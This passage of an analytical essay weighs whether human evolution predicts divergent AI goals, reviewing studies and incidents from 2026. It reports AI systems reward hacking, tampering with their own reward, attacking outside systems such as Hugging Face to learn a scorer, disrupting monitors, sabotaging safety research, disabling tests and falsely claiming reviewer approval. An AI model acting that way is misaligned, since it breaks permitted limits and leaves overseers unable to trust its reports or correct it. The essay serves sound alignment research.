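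Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second stage, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. For example, an agent trained to seek red crosses and then black rings would tend to keep seeking red things or crosses to some extent. This resembles the standard story about humans, in which early wants persisted after humans became able to plan. The experiment shows that something similar can happen under gradient descent, but not that this is why human goals diverged.

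The study also gives critics of the analogy some support. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and its predictions held for kinds of training they had not used to fit it. If such predictions are possible for large systems, developers could foresee divergent motives and choose their training accordingly. But the model's rules may not carry over easily to other agents. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.

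### Systems that pursue the score

In the coin experiment, the network learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which developers give a system a goal that imperfectly represents the one they intended. In one experiment it describes, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to human evaluators without becoming more accurate. Behaviour that scores well in a way the developers did not intend is called reward hacking.

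An AI system that deliberately seeks a high score has a goal close to its training objective. That goal differs from what its developers wanted, but much less, if at all, from what they rewarded. Humans with a comparable goal would try to have as many genetic offspring as possible, and men would be eager to donate to sperm banks. Evidence of reward-seeking is therefore bad news for developers, but it is not evidence of the kind of divergence seen in humans. Many discussions of recent incidents conflate the two.

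*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from MIRI, summarizes a November 2025 study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic found that learning to reward hack drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Sabotaging safety research is not an obvious way to earn points, so this result looks more like a divergence in motive than most reward hacking does. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable also helped somewhat, but Rogero notes that this method has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works.

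A later experiment at Anthropic produced a narrower motive. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments in which they knew it could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The version they started from never made unauthorized attacks. Yet when there was no clear grader, or no harmful option that would score well, the trained model appeared aligned. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or a desire for reward beyond the task at hand.

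That fits pursuit of the training signal much better than pursuit of an unrelated goal. It also bears on Turner's prediction that ordinary training would not produce reward-seeking. But the willingness to tamper with reward meets only part of his proposed test, and Turner could reasonably object that the 80 environments are not ordinary training, since they were chosen because a model can cheat in them. Qi and colleagues consider them a plausible stand-in for a training run whose developers made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

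Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to measure the motive directly. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy read that graders reward a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style, and the other copy read the reverse. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

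gap = rate when the grader favours it − rate when the leadership favours it

If the first copy used the style 90 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 60 percentage points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap. The comparison matters because reading about a style may by itself make a model use it more.

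The researchers applied this method to several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow during the run, while the model's preferences between other authorities changed much less. In a related test, the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The method also gave sensible results on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. But Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Only the second would have the kind of hidden motive that worries Yudkowsky most.

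The most prominent case outside an experiment occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, examined the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, so its conclusion about motive is a considered judgement rather than a measurement.

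On that reading, the agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so they were not making a plain error, and they showed no goal unrelated to scoring. But this was a test, and passing it would not necessarily bring any reward that changes the network. An agent that still cares about the scorer is pursuing something that used to accompany reward, much as people pursue sweetness in food that does them no good. One could call this a small divergence in motive. The main lesson is still about what training rewarded, because a long history of automated scoring selects for something close to a wish to satisfy scorers.

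Misunderstanding can't explain all such behaviour. Rogero reproduces a 2025 METR test in which a model reward hacked in 80 percent of attempts. The rate was 95 percent when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, and 70 percent when METR asked it not to reward hack. A system that had misread the task should have reward hacked much less once the instructions were clear. Other cases do look like errors, or at least like habits with no purpose. OpenAI found that one of its reward models gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT became preoccupied with them as a result.

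### Failures that researchers can reduce

The evidence on mitigation is more encouraging than the incidents alone would suggest. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to correct other models. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten failures, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and giving in to a user's false beliefs. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the faulty model for about half an hour and used what it had learned to try again, repeating this process for up to 48 hours.

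For each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved. A method that raised a model from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 scored 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

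For each of the ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods chosen with the help of that benchmark did better in almost all of the open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the best ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which humans had submitted any. Chen and colleagues say this comparison is uneven because the humans could not revise their ideas and each winning method was the best of roughly 150.

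This counts against the view that developers can only hide symptoms. Evolution had no intervention of this sort. Still, several of the ten failures, such as unsupported claims, are closer to errors than to goals. The main experiments used small models, with about two to seven billion weights, but further runs on models with 32 and 72 billion weights also reduced the ten failures together.

A harder problem is that a benchmark measures a model's behaviour rather than its motive. A reward-seeking model that recognizes a test of honesty has a reason to be honest during it, so training it to pass more such tests might improve its behaviour without changing its motive. Højmark and colleagues raise this problem for alignment evaluations generally. One lesson from the model that Qi and colleagues trained is that its misalignment is very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests.

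*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that if AI systems do safety research, their results could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if none of the systems tries to sabotage the work. The danger is greatest for tasks without a clear test of success. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, so their success provides little evidence about failures that nobody knows how to measure.

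### Which rates exist

Most of these studies can't be used to estimate how common divergent goals are. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at the end of the level, and Qi and colleagues picked environments that invited cheating. Anthropic (2026) describes its summer 2026 simulations of several companies' models as a record of what it finds when it actively looks for serious misalignment. Like the example of human evolution, these studies show that optimization can produce divergent goals without showing how often it does, but they involve gradient descent rather than natural selection. A failure found by searching hard may be rare, although developers would still want to know about it.

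Some other studies count failures in a set of cases that nobody assembled from known failures:

| Source | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, cited by Rogero | Attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to reward hack on an early version of one coding benchmark | About 80% |
| Cursor, cited by Rogero | Successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8, from 731 runs on a coding benchmark, that retrieved a known answer | 63% |
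| Chen and colleagues | Runs by automated researchers in which monitors detected cheating | 2.4% of 1,601 |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Real coding sessions with severe evasion of monitoring, or severe misreporting of success | About 2% of 8,600 for each |

The last row comes closest to a rate for everyday use. In about 170 of the 8,600 sessions (2 percent), agents did things such as falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved their work. In some cases they reasoned that they should not disable a test and then disabled it anyway, which is hard to explain as a simple mistake. The much higher rates in the first two rows come from demanding benchmarks where cheating may have been the easiest way to succeed, which would partly explain the gap between 2 and 80 percent.

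These figures count runs or sessions, many of which can come from one trained model, so they don't measure how often training produces systems with divergent goals. If five models each handled a fifth of the sessions, a 2 percent rate could mean that all five each misbehave in 2 percent of their sessions, or that one misbehaves in 10 percent and the other four never do. The counts also record behaviour, which can have causes other than a divergent motive.

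Brown and Young avoided the problem of repeated sessions by training a separate agent for every combination in their design. But they measured which objects agents prefer when training had not determined the preference, so their 89.73 percent figure measures consistency. Nobody in these studies has trained a large, representative set of capable systems and counted how many ended up with goals other than their training objectives. Doing so would be extremely expensive and would require a reliable way to recognize a goal.

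The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Rogero lists two comparisons in which they generally do, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third in which more capable models cheated less overall. He is more confident that their cheating has become more sophisticated. Although a survey of reward hacking naturally gathers cases of it, the mixed result doesn't especially suit the survey's sponsor, MIRI, which has long argued that advanced AI is extremely dangerous.

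### Direct evidence against the analogy

The post *the evolution argument sucks* argues that even poor direct evidence about AI systems is much better than an analogy with evolution. In 2015, its author thought it very likely that any AI that behaved even remotely intelligently would have easily observable goals, because intelligence and goals go together in animals. Language models then learned to hold intelligent conversations while showing little sign of pursuing any goals. People who had reasoned from animals would have been wrong, and they could discover this only by looking at the systems themselves.

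The post is right about whether divergent goals are possible at all. The coin agent and its successors show that gradient descent can produce systems that competently pursue something other than what their training rewarded, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the transfer premise. Experiments such as those of Brown and Young are also far more informative than the human case about which goals training produces, because researchers can change one condition at a time and retrain the agent.

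The post's example also shows how direct evidence goes out of date. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked toward shared aims for days, yet someone who had studied only chatbots that answered one message at a time might have concluded that advanced AI would have no significant goals. Evidence about current systems applies directly to future ones only to the extent that the two are alike, so it also depends on a transfer premise, though a much less demanding one.

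Defenders of the analogy can therefore reply that a maze agent has no general intelligence, and that only humans show what happens to the goals of a system that has it. This reply was strong in 2022 but is considerably weaker now. Automated researchers read the literature, devise training methods and improve on them for up to two days. In July 2026, hundreds of agents divided up work among themselves and found options that the people running the test had not intended. Such systems are general enough for their failures to count as evidence about general systems, even if they are less capable than people in other ways.

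Humans remain the only example of a product of optimization whose abilities grew so far beyond those of its ancestors that it could remake its surroundings, with no one in a position to correct its goals. No AI system has yet done anything comparable, and developers were able to stop and study the ones that misbehaved. If the greatest danger comes from a system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped, results from systems that people can stop do not fully show how such a system would behave.

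The human case fills that gap only a little. It is one outcome of a process with no developers, and it can't show how goals change as ability increases step by step. The 2026 studies have begun to show this, and not all of their results resemble the human case. As training went on, o3 moved closer to what its graders rewarded, whereas people who learned about genetic fitness mostly kept wanting what they had wanted before.
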